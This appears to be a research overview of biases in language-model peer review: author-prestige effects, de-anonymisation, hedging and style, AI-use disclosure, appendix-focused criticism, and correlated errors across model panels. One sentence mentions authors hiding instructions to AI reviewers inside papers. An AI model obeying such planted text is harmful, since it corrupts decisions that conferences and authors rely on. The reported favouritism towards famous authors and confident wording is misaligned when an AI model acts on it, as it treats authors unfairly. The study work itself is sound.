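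With so many responses, even a tiny effect is statistically significant, but the responses cover only ten papers. All ten had appeared in a leading journal, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect the effect to be larger for weaker papers, where a small change in score can change the decision. The title *Prestige over merit* claims more than these results support, since the experiment did not test whether a weak paper from Harvard would score higher than a strong one from Bridgewater State.

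Naming an author had a larger effect than where the author worked. The share of rejection recommendations fell by 1.7 percentage points when the prompt named an author, compared with a 0.5-point penalty for a low-prestige university. An LLM may rate a paper as less credible when no author is named, so scores for anonymous papers are not a neutral midpoint between those for famous and unknown authors.

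To see where the preference might come from, the researchers had a related OpenAI model write 8,000 CVs for the same invented people. The CVs of those placed at Harvard and Stanford listed more publications and citations, and much more often included tenure. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive universities. The model seems to associate famous universities with career success, and this could also raise a paper's score.

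Famous authors' names had a larger effect in an experiment on economics papers. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 versions of each of 330 papers from 110 journals, with different author names, different universities or no author. Four LLMs rated every version on a six-point scale from definite rejection to immediate acceptance.

GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher when they carried the name of a leading male economist than when they were anonymous. That difference is about two-thirds of the standard deviation of its ratings across papers in the same study, and larger than the difference between its ratings of papers from the top 25 journals and those from journals ranked 51st to 75th. Gemma and Llama also favoured the famous economists, but Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. All four models gave higher ratings to papers from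 MIT and Harvard.

The three models that favoured famous economists favoured the men more than the women. Randomly generated names, male or female, made no difference compared with anonymous papers. The gender gap therefore appeared only among famous people, and may partly reflect differences in how famous they are.

GPT-4o mini responded strongly to the names of famous economists but, in the study by Howell and colleagues, only weakly to universities. These results are compatible, since a leading economist's name identifies a person with a known record, while a university affiliation gives little information about an individual researcher. The papers and scales also differed, so the two results do not prove that names matter more than affiliations.

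### Tests on newer models

The nine models in *Justice in Judgment* date from 2024 and early 2025, and several are small. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on 600 papers from ICLR 2026. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Each model rated every paper four times, once with no author named and once with each of three author descriptions, which ranged from a less established researcher with few publications to a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations.

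In four of the five models, the average rating rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points between the lowest and the highest description of the author's reputation. For Claude Opus 5, it rose by 0.5. The preference for famous authors has therefore not disappeared as models have improved. These figures are not directly comparable with Gemini's 0.18 points, because the prompt stated the author's reputation outright. A real paper would give only a name and a university, and the LLM would have to know what reputation they implied.

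A second study of ICLR 2026 papers, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), found no effect of university prestige. Alharbi gave 165 papers to two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Qwen's average score was 7.43 for anonymous papers, 7.44 with authors from prestigious universities and 7.38 with authors from obscure ones. Pixtral's averages were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08.

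This study is weak evidence that LLMs are fair, for two reasons. The obscure universities were invented, so the models could not have learned anything about them. The models also hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones, and a reviewer that gives nearly every paper the same score cannot favour anyone by much. When the models read only the text, their average scores stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 for clear rejections, borderline papers and clear acceptances, while the human averages for these groups ranged from 3.4 to 6.8.

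The effect seems to depend more on the specific model than on how new it is. *Justice in Judgment* found almost no effect in the hard ratings of Llama 3.1 70B but a clear one in those of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Four of the five newer models showed a pattern that the fifth did not. A conference therefore cannot predict how one model will behave from a result on another.

### How human reviewers compare

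Human reviewers also respond to authors' names. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment that the programme chairs ran while choosing papers for the 2017 Web Search and Data Mining conference (WSDM). They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups, and only one group could see who the authors were. Each paper received two reviewers from each group, so the chairs could compare the groups' scores for the same papers.

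Seeing the authors multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for papers from a top company. For example, if a paper had a 25% chance of a positive review without the reviewer knowing the authors, seeing them would raise that chance to about 35% for a paper from a top university and about 41% for one from a top company. For papers with a female author, the odds were multiplied by 0.78, but this result was not statistically significant.

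The comparison is complicated because reviewers had bid for the papers they wanted. Those who could see who the authors were bid for 22% fewer papers and preferred papers from top institutions. Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may therefore have reviewed the same paper for different reasons. *The role of author identities in peer review* points to other published concerns about the design and the statistics. But *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, which reports a field experiment on 530 conference submissions, also found that reviewers who knew who the authors were favoured senior ones.

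The largest effect among human reviewers involved a Nobel laureate. As Pataranutaporn and colleagues recount, Huber and colleagues (2022) invited 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper that the laureate had written with a little-known early-career researcher. When the invitation and the paper showed only the laureate's name, 22.6% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% when they showed no name and 65.4% when they showed only the junior author's. The study used one paper and an unusually famous author, so it doesn't show how strong the effect usually is.

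At the other extreme, *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021) found that universities and countries made almost no difference to how scientists rated an abstract. In this survey experiment, 4,147 scientists in six disciplines rated an abstract randomly attributed to a prestigious American university, a less prestigious American university or a less prestigious university elsewhere. The abstract was otherwise the same within each discipline.

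The researchers could rule out average differences larger than about 0.28 points in either direction on a scale from 4 to 20, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Of 36 comparisons within disciplines, two were statistically significant, and one of those favoured the less prestigious university. But the scientists were reading an abstract in a survey, with nothing at stake. Nielsen and colleagues note that the effect could be larger in real reviewing, and that their survey did not test whether people skip work from obscure institutions without reading it.

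Evidence from ICLR itself falls between these extremes. Zhao and colleagues also studied the human ratings of more than 18,000 ICLR 2026 papers, sorting universities and companies into ten tiers. They compared papers posted as preprints before reviewing began, whose authors a reviewer could easily find, with papers that had no public version until after the decisions. For papers without a preprint, the rating rose by 0.050 points with each step up in the average tier of the authors' institutions, which may simply mean that researchers at better-known places wrote better papers. For papers with a preprint, it rose by 0.071 points per tier.

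The visibility of the authors might account for the difference of 0.021 points per tier, or 0.19 points between the top and bottom tiers. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers averaged over all the authors but not when they used only the first author's institution (p = 0.31). Authors who post preprints may also differ from those who wait. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier study of five years of ICLR papers, which found that early posting had a small effect on acceptance, about the same for well-known and little-known authors.

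A second analysis of ICLR, *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), found the advantage at a different stage. Among papers with equal scores, those from prestigious institutions were more likely to be accepted. After statistical correction, this gap remained in the decisions made after review but not in the reviewers' scores. An area chair might be favouring the institution, or might have noticed strengths that the scores didn't reflect.

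None of these studies asked people and LLMs to rate the same papers under the same invented authors, so it is unclear whether an LLM adds to the bias of human reviewers, shares it or would reduce it. The effects that Zhao and colleagues found were larger for LLMs than for people, but the LLMs were given a description of the author, while human reviewers would have had to look the authors up.

### Does double-blind review solve the problem?

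The main objection to this research is that AI conferences do not show reviewers who wrote a paper, so an LLM receives no name or university when a reviewer uploads an anonymous submission. All the LLM experiments described above supplied that information, so they measure what an LLM does when it is given the author's identity. For the bias to affect a double-blind conference, the LLM would have to identify the author from memory, from the content of the paper or from a web search.

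Language models can identify who wrote some papers from memory. Before their experiment, Howell and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o mini recognised the ten papers they had chosen. Without internet access, it correctly named who wrote six of them, although the journal had published all ten after the model's training data ended. The researchers attribute this to preprints and press coverage from before that date. The model stopped recognising the papers only after they altered the titles and abstracts.

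These were papers from a leading journal, and some had already been in the news, so six out of ten is probably far above the rate for ordinary submissions. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting papers, tested whether the model that scored the papers remembered which ones had been published. The researchers asked it about each paper, giving it first the title alone and then the title and authors. All the decisions came after the model's training data ended, and its answers were only guesses. So an LLM is most likely to remember work that circulated widely before submission, which tends to come from well-known groups.

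The content of a paper gives weaker clues to who wrote it. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave LLMs a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors, one of whom had written it. The papers were newer than the models' training data. Qwen2.5-72B ranked the real author first in 42% of cases. Twenty graduate researchers given the same task did so in 11%.

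Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time, so the human figure is below chance and makes a poor baseline. The LLM was about twice as accurate as chance, but its advantage depended on the other four names. When these were researchers from unrelated fields, the LLM's shortlist averaged 1.8 names and contained the real author 84% of the time. In the hardest case, when they worked on closely related topics, the shortlist averaged 2.8 names and contained the real author 51% of the time, compared with 56% for a random shortlist of that length.

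An LLM can therefore often tell which field's researchers might have written a paper, but this experiment gives little reason to think an abstract lets it distinguish close competitors. A reviewer also doesn't have a list of five names that is sure to include the right one. A full paper holds more clues than an abstract, such as references to the authors' own earlier work. According to Tomkins and colleagues, Hill and Provost had already built an automatic system that identified authors with 40–50% accuracy, or 80% when the author had published at least 100 papers.

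A web search is the easiest way to identify a paper's authors. Of the ICLR 2026 papers that reached a decision, 37.8% had a public preprint before reviewing began, and searching for the title of such a paper is likely to reveal who wrote it. A human reviewer can choose not to search, but an LLM with a search tool may find the preprint while looking for related work, and the reviewer may not notice. AAAI's reviewing system, for example, searched the web when it judged a paper's significance. None of these studies measured how often such searches reveal the authors, or whether an LLM that finds them changes its score.

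Double-blind review therefore probably removes most of the favouritism towards well-known authors and institutions when the LLM has no search tool and the paper is not already well known. It protects less when the LLM can search and a preprint exists. Papers from famous groups are more likely to remain exposed, because their preprints are more likely to have attracted attention. But Gloire and Mitra found that their LLMs identified senior and junior authors about equally well from abstracts, so recognition from content alone may not favour famous people.

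A conference that runs its own LLM can control what the LLM reads. Howell and colleagues recommend removing every sign of the authors' identity, which a conference can enforce more reliably for a program than for a person. Removing names is easy, but hiding a paper that the LLM already knows is harder, since a conference cannot rewrite titles and abstracts the way Howell and colleagues did. Alharbi deleted the acknowledgements and reference lists, but without references an LLM cannot check whether a paper cites the right work. Turning off web search would remove another way to identify the authors, but it would also make it harder for the LLM to judge novelty.

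Telling the LLM to ignore prestige seems to work less well. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) tested eight LLMs on a different task, recommending papers to a user. It found that 39.2% of recommendations changed when only details such as the publication venue and the authors' institutions changed. The venue mattered more than the institution. The leading commercial models were less susceptible than the small open ones, but a mild instruction to disregard authority made the commercial models more biased. Instructions also reduced mentions of prestige more than they reduced its influence on the recommendations, so a review's score may depend on the authors' university even if the review never mentions it.

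## Do language models reward the way a paper is written?

Double-blind review hides an author's name but not their prose, which reflects their first language, their training and the writing tools they can afford. In a 2026 experiment, LLM reviewers gave papers lower scores when the claims were hedged with many words such as "may" and "likely". Whether the English read like a native speaker's made almost no difference. LLM-assisted reviews seem more favorable to papers that an LLM helped to write, but most of that difference disappears when researchers compare reviews of the same paper.

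### What anonymous prose reveals

Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, studied 76,453 reviews of 20,827 papers submitted to ICLR between 2018 and 2024. They sorted countries by whether Stanford University requires applicants from them to take an English test. Papers received lower ratings when more of their authors worked in countries whose applicants must take the test. Reviewers also praised the writing of these papers less and criticised it more. The pattern remained after Lepp and Smith accounted for reviewers' comments on matters such as novelty and accuracy.

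The country of an author's institution only roughly indicates their first language, and some of these papers may have been harder to read, so the study cannot show how much of the gap is prejudice. The gap narrowed a little after ChatGPT's release, but for most groups the change was not statistically significant. The exception was authors in China, whom reviewers afterwards rated no more harshly than anyone else.

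Lepp and Smith also interviewed 14 conference participants, 13 of whom had a first language other than English. Some said they took missing plurals or wrong tenses as signs of a non-native author and then trusted the research less. Since ChatGPT's release, AI-sounding phrasing has become another possible sign. One interviewee thought that non-native speakers used ChatGPT more and said that a paper in "GPT-style" left a negative impression. Another, while explaining why AI phrasing lowered her trust, remembered that she had just said the same about grammatical errors and said, "Damned if you do! Damned if you don't!" The interviews show that reviewers sometimes reason this way, but 14 volunteers are too few to show how often.

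The way a paper is written may also influence human reviewers. In a 2020 study by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, reviewers rated scientific abstracts somewhat lower when they were in non-native-like English than when the same content was in native-like English, though the researchers called their evidence preliminary.

### The same paper in four styles

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested LLM reviewers in *Style over Substance?* by having Claude Opus 5 write four versions of each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half accepted and half rejected. Two versions imitated the academic English of native and non-native speakers, and the other two expressed the paper's claims with high and low confidence. They instructed Claude to keep every result, number, citation and technical term, and to make no grammatical mistakes. Six LLMs then reviewed the anonymous versions one at a time and scored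 them from 1 to 10.

The native and non-native versions differed mainly in range of vocabulary, stock academic phrases and sentence structure. For example, the original said that studying an effect "is challenging", while the non-native version began "To study such effects in a systematic way is difficult". For every LLM, the average scores of the two versions differed by at most about 0.1 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Four of the six LLMs rated the native version slightly higher for clarity, but this did not carry over to the overall score.

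The LLMs could detect the difference. When the researchers told them to give substantial weight to writing style, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the native version for 44% of papers and the non-native version for 10%. Without that instruction, it showed no preference. The non-native versions were in fluent, error-free English, of the kind an experienced researcher might write in a second language, so the experiment doesn't show how LLMs score papers with grammatical errors.

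How confidently a paper was worded mattered much more. The researchers counted hedges and boosters (emphatic words such as "clearly" and "demonstrates"). The original papers averaged 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6. The table shows the average scores and how often one version of a paper scored higher than the other.

| LLM reviewer | Hedged version | Authors' original | Confident version | Confident beat hedged | Hedged beat confident |
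|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.17 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.52 | 5.29 | 4.74 | 36% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 | 6.73 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen3 VL | 7.71 | 8.02 | 8.02 | 36% | 10% |
| GLM 4.7 | 5.34 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 55% | 19% |

All six LLMs scored the confident version higher on average, by between 0.14 and 0.78 points. They also gave it higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, so bolder wording raised their ratings of the science itself. The researchers set an acceptance threshold of 4.5. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose scores clustered around that threshold, 21% of papers passed only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged one. With Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL, almost no decisions changed because nearly every version passed.

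Hedging seems to lower scores more than confident writing raises them. All six LLMs scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions above the originals, by 0.07 and 0.12 points. Two others scored them lower than the originals. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored both rewrites at least half a point below the originals, so something about the rewriting itself may have lowered the scores. One possible cause is an instruction to delete all references to appendices, since a claim may look weaker without its pointer to a proof.

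The researchers then edited the hedges and boosters separately, using three of the LLMs. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered their scores with all three, but removing boosters made a significant difference only with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding boosters to the hedged versions lowered their scores further, perhaps because text that is both emphatic and tentative reads oddly.

Few authors write 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, so ordinary differences in caution would lower scores by less than the table shows. If the penalty were proportional to the number of hedges, a paper with twice the usual number would lose only about 0.05 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The real penalty is probably larger, because the first few hedges seem to matter most. Versions with 7 hedges per 1,000 words lost to the confident ones about as often as those with 13.6.

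The rewriting did not keep the content exactly the same either. Macharla Vasu and colleagues illustrate their method with passages from their own paper. The confident version of one passage changes "the rewrite should preserve the scientific content" to say that it "preserves" the content, which turns a requirement into a claim of success. In the hedged version of another, the largest measured effect only "appears to occur" in the model where the researchers measured it. A careful human reviewer might also mark down authors who seem unsure of their own numbers. The researchers used automated checks on the content, and no human reviewers scored the versions.

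Researchers tend to hedge when their evidence is weak, so an LLM is not always wrong to lower its score for hedging. In this experiment, though, every version had the same evidence, and an author who admits uncertainty would score lower than one who overstates the same result.

### Papers that a language model helped to write

If LLMs prefer a certain kind of prose, they might favour papers written by LLMs. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that LLM reviewers favoured LLM-written papers in a simulation where LLMs wrote some of the papers and reviewed all of them. The study then took the 15 pairs of papers in which the LLM reviewers had most strongly favoured the LLM-written one, and asked people with graduate training in computer science to compare them. Two people judged each pair. People preferred the human-written paper in 17 of the 30 judgments (56.7%) and the LLM-written one in 10 (33.3%). A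 split at least that uneven would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

Real conference reviews provide much more data. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) applied the word-frequency method of Liang and colleagues to papers and reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025. The researchers counted a text as LLM-assisted if the method attributed more than 15% of it to an LLM. Only 3.3% of the ICLR 2025 papers exceeded that threshold, so the papers they call human probably include many that an LLM had lightly polished.

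| Average score | Human review | LLM-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| LLM-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

LLM-assisted reviews gave both kinds of paper higher scores, by 0.63 points for LLM-assisted papers and 0.25 points for other papers. This is an interaction effect, meaning that the effect of an LLM-assisted review depends on whether the paper is LLM-assisted too. The interaction is 0.63 − 0.25 = 0.38 points, and it was still 0.376 after Sharma and colleagues adjusted for research area.

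These averages come partly from different papers, which may differ in quality, so the researchers, like Russo Latona and colleagues, compared scores within each paper. They used the 10,945 papers with at least one LLM-assisted review and one human review. Scores in LLM-assisted reviews were 0.340 points higher than in human reviews for LLM-assisted papers and 0.244 points higher for human-written papers. The difference between these two gaps, the interaction effect, shrank from 0.376 to 0.096 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.058).

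Sharma and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the quality of the papers. They set aside one human review of each paper and used its score as a measure of quality. LLM-assisted reviews scored the weakest papers, those rated 3 or lower on that measure, about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did. For medium and strong papers, the gap was close to zero. About 52% of LLM-assisted papers fell into the weakest group, compared with 28% of human papers.

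A rough calculation shows that this could explain the observed difference without any preference for LLM prose. If LLM-assisted reviews add 0.45 points to weak papers and nothing to the rest, the average bonus is 0.52 × 0.45 = 0.23 points for LLM-assisted papers and 0.28 × 0.45 = 0.13 points for human-written ones. The difference is about 0.1 points, close to the 0.096 that the researchers observed.

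The study still cannot exclude a modest preference, because the two middle quality groups contained only 66 and 65 LLM-assisted papers, too few to rule out a gap of a few tenths of a point. A regression on the middle groups found extra leniency of around 0.5 points, but it again compared different papers.

Human reviewers scored the same papers differently. They gave LLM-assisted papers about a point less than human-written ones among the weakest papers, but scored both kinds alike among the strongest. Some of the one-point gap may reflect quality instead of a dislike of LLM prose, because a single review is a noisy measure of quality and the LLM-assisted papers in the lowest group may have been weaker than the human-written ones. Reviewers who used an LLM also gave the weak LLM-assisted papers lower scores, but the gap was smaller.

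The researchers also had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, review some of the ICLR 2025 papers on its own. It gave nearly everything a 6 or a 7. A reviewer like this helps weak papers most, since a score of 6.5 is 2.5 points above a human score of 4 but only half a point above a 6. GPT-4o's scores exceeded the human ones by 2.25 points for LLM-assisted papers and by 1.62 for human-written papers. When the researchers repeated the test on accepted papers only, the two gaps were nearly equal.

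Generous reviews do not always lead to acceptance, because area chairs can overrule them. ICLR's final decisions agreed with 73.8% of LLM-assisted reviews and 77.7% of human ones. The detection method also found substantial LLM text in up to 49% of the area chairs' summaries at ICLR 2025. Papers with such a summary were more likely to be accepted than other papers with the same average score, spread of scores and research area. Their odds were about 1.24 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 55%. This may be because lenient area chairs use LLMs more often, or because area chairs save LLMs for acceptances, which are easier to write up.

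### Declaring the use of AI

ICLR requires authors to explain in each 2027 submission how they used AI, so a reviewer's LLM will usually read that explanation. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) tested whether the explanation affects the score. They replaced only this explanation in 150 submissions. The new statements ranged from no AI use, to help with writing, code or research, to an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments under the authors' supervision, to a paper written entirely by AI. Six AI reviewers wrote 23,652 reviews, with scores from 0 to 10.

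Declaring AI help with writing, code or research did not measurably lower a paper's score. The average differences from the "no AI" statement lay between −0.07 and +0.13 points, and the 95% confidence intervals excluded a penalty of more than 0.21 points. The table shows the change in score for the two statements that described more extensive AI use. Each LLM either gave only a rating or wrote a review before rating the paper.

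| LLM reviewer | AI agent, rating only | AI agent, with review | AI wrote it all, rating only | AI wrote it all, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

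Every reviewer gave lower ratings to papers that AI had supposedly written. For the agent statement, the penalty was statistically significant for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and the sixth reviewer, Jev, a model that returns probabilities for each possible rating instead of text. All five LLMs gave a smaller penalty when they wrote a review first. In seven of eight comparisons, the reviewers, none of which came from OpenAI, lowered their ratings more when the agent was named as ChatGPT than when it was named as Claude or Gemini. These differences were small, and the researchers did not test them directly.

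Even a small average penalty can change whether a paper is accepted. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer ranks all the papers and the top 27.4% are accepted. They then added the agent statement to one accepted paper at a time. With the AI reviewers that had shown a significant penalty, the share of these papers rejected was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than when the papers were reviewed again unchanged. At a real conference, the other reviewers and the area chair should weaken the effect. The effect would also change if most authors declared agent use, because acceptance depends on a paper's rank, not just its score.

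The agent statement was blunter than most real ones. Of 159 real statements that the researchers classified, 24 described AI doing research work largely on its own, usually in softer terms such as "assisted". None of the 159 reported using no AI. The experiment used only one wording for each level of AI use. Among the statements that admitted AI use, only the one saying AI had written everything did not say the authors took responsibility for the work. The LLMs ran at a low reasoning setting.

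Leysen and colleagues call the penalty a bias because the papers were otherwise identical. The AI reviewers had no access to the code or data, so they lowered the score without checking the experiments, though one could argue that experiments run by an agent deserve extra suspicion. Authors who expect this penalty have an incentive to understate what the AI did.

### Criticism from the appendix

LLMs and people also respond differently to how a paper is divided between the main text and the appendix. The appendix follows the references and contains proofs, extra results and experimental details, usually without a page limit. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, used a simple prompt to have four recent GPT and Claude models write conference-style reviews of 800 papers with appendices of at least 15 pages. An LLM then traced every criticism to the section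 of the paper it came from.

For ICLR 2027 papers, 62% of the LLMs' criticisms drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% of those in human reviews from 2021 to 2024. Only 14% of the LLMs' criticisms came from the appendix alone, so many of the others that used it compared it with the main text. Newer models use the appendix more often, in 60% to 70% of criticisms for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with less than 30% for GPT-5.

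People who criticised the appendix often complained that authors had moved essential material there. Presentation accounted for 32% of their appendix-related criticisms but 2% of the LLMs'. The LLMs concentrated on methods, results and analysis. They looked for small mismatches between sections and asked for more experiments or statistical tests.

Published reviews have begun to criticize material in the appendix more often, as LLM reviews do. In ICLR reviews written between 2020 and 2024, the share of criticisms that involved the appendix stayed between 6% and 10.5%. It rose to 11.3% in 2025 and 27.6% in 2026. If people still drew 8.4% of their criticisms from the appendix and LLMs 62%, about 36% of the criticisms in the 2026 reviews would have to come from LLMs to produce the 2026 figure. This is a rough estimate, since reviewers may have used other models or prompts, or changed their own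 reading habits. Ghosh and colleagues stress that the rise coincides with the release of new models but does not prove that LLMs caused it.

The results show that authors who document their work thoroughly give an LLM more material to criticise. A hurried area chair may mistake a long list of minor points for a sign of a weak paper. But finding an error in an appendix improves the paper, and the results do not show that a long appendix hurts a paper's chances. The researchers did not check whether the criticisms were correct or whether they lowered scores. They also compared LLM reviews of recent papers with human reviews of older ones, and their samples contained only papers with long appendices.

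### Who gains and who loses

AI editing is cheap, so it could remove a long-standing disadvantage for authors who write in a second language. They already use it heavily, according to *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025). *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined 21.36 million abstracts and found that in 2024 vocabulary became more complex and sentence structure simpler, most strongly in texts from non-native English settings.

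*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of papers produced by researchers whose abstracts began to show signs of LLM use with the number produced by similar researchers. On three preprint sites, the output of researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions rose by 43% to 89% after adoption. For researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, it rose by 24% to 46%. The study excluded the core AI fields and could not prove that LLMs caused the increase. Researchers who are about to publish a lot also have more chances to be detected as LLM users.

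Experiments on LLM reviewers give some support to the idea that language editing helps. The reviewers barely penalised fluent non-native English or a declaration of help with writing, so an author who uses an LLM only to correct grammar probably risks little with an LLM reviewer. However, the experiments don't show how much an LLM reviewer would have penalised the uncorrected version. The benefit is less certain with human reviewers, since some of the people Lepp and Smith interviewed also distrusted ChatGPT's style.

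Reviewing with language models probably disadvantages authors who state their uncertainty plainly or admit that an agent ran their experiments. Strong papers may also lose places when LLM-assisted reviews raise the scores of weak ones, because a conference accepts a limited number of papers. These are inferences from simulated reviews and score comparisons, and nobody has traced either effect to a decision at a real conference.

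Changes in presentation alone can raise the scores that AI reviewers give. Some authors have gone further and hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers.

Polished writing is also becoming a poorer guide to quality for everyone. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of papers' prose by sentence and word length. In ICLR 2024 papers, more complex prose was associated with higher review scores when no LLM text was detected, but with lower scores when the paper was LLM-assisted. They warn that reviewers who can no longer rely on the writing may turn to the authors' reputation and institution, which would undo part of the benefit of AI editing for less established authors.

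## Do language models make the same mistakes as one another?

To a large extent, they do. When researchers gave 1,404 papers to eight LLMs from different model families, the eight together scored them only as well as two or three human reviewers, because the models tended to misjudge the same papers in the same direction. In real reviews at ICLR, two reviewers of the same paper raised the same problems more often in 2027 than in 2026, and most often when a detector had flagged both reviews as LLM text. A single model's scores vary from run to run, though, and a new version can be far stricter than the last.

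### Why shared errors survive averaging

Averaging more reviews reduces noise but not errors that the reviewers share, such as the bias in the earlier example of a famous and an unknown laboratory. If each reviewer misses a paper's true score by about 1.5 points and the errors are independent, the typical error of the average is 1.5 divided by the square root of the number of reviewers, or 0.75 for four reviewers and less than 0.4 for sixteen. But if every reviewer also overlooks the same flaw in the experiments and scores a paper worth 6 a point too high, the average will be about 7 however many reviewers there are, and adding more will only make that wrong score look more certain.

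Correlated errors are mistakes that several reviewers make on the same papers in the same direction. They can come from a shared bias towards famous laboratories or from a shared gap in knowledge unrelated to who wrote the paper. If all reviewers are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, a panel of n reviewers is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, eight reviewers are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. A hundred are equivalent to about 3.3, and adding more barely changes that.

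*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much the errors of nine LLMs overlapped when they judged 1,000 items with known answers, a task unrelated to peer review. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

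### Eight models on one panel

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, Yuxiang Wei and others, 2026) ran the equivalent test on 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The panel of eight LLMs included Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models. Individually, the LLMs agreed with human reviewers about as well as another human did. Together, the eight matched human scores only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people would have. The LLMs' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

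If each LLM is as accurate as one person and human errors are independent, then by the formula a value of 2.4 to 3.0 implies a correlation of 0.24 to 0.33 between the LLMs' errors. An LLM panel of any size would then be worth roughly three or four people at most. But ICLR 2027 papers had only about three reviews each, so a few LLMs could still supply scores nearly as good as a current panel's. The case against adding a ninth LLM is therefore stronger than the case against using a second.

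The study defines an error as a departure from the human scores, since nobody knows a paper's true quality. If all eight LLMs noticed a real flaw that the human reviewers had missed, the study would count this as a shared error. Its count of missed weaknesses also treats the human reviews as the standard. Together, the eight LLM reviews left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised, but the study gave the LLMs no credit for problems that only they found.

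The study also tested the LLMs in the later stages of a conference. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). The shared errors lasted through the rebuttal and into the area chair's decision. When nine LLMs acted as area chairs, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers after reading AI reviews, and on 5.8% after reading the human reviews. After reading the AI reviews of one paper that the conference had rejected, all nine accepted it, but most rejected it after reading the human reviews. The comparison favours the human reviews because the conference had used them to reach its decision.

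The team tried six remedies, including making the panel more diverse, pointing out weaknesses it had missed and discouraging the models from conforming. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. Mueller recommends using LLM reviews to raise concerns and keeping a person involved in the scoring.

LLMs also share errors when they grade other kinds of text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected 84 wrong answers that a different type of model had given with high confidence. Three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as that model in 218 of 252 verdicts, against an expected 121. However, some of these "errors" may be defensible, because human raters were unanimous on only 5 of the 72 items that several people had rated.

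When models share errors, a second LLM review may do little to protect an author from a mistake in the first. The author may face the same mistake again after resubmitting the paper if reviewers at the next conference use the same models.

### Repeated criticisms in real reviews

Mueller's panels were simulations, but Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, studied reviews that conferences and journals actually received, including 299,168 from ICLR between 2020 and 2027. An LLM, GPT-6 Luna, listed the problems each review raised. In a separate step, it grouped problems from different reviews of the same paper only if they described the same fault in the same part.

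Gusev defines the overlap between two reviews as the number of problems they share, divided by the length of the shorter list. Suppose one reviewer raises five problems, another raises eight, and only a missing baseline is on both lists. The overlap is 1/5, or 20%. He averaged this over all pairs of reviews of each paper, then over all papers.

| ICLR reviews during the discussion phase | 2026 | 2027 |
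|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between two reviews | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Problems raised per review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Problems that two reviews share | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| Different problems raised by three reviews together | 19.9 | 19.0 |
| New problems that a third review adds | 6.12 | 5.46 |
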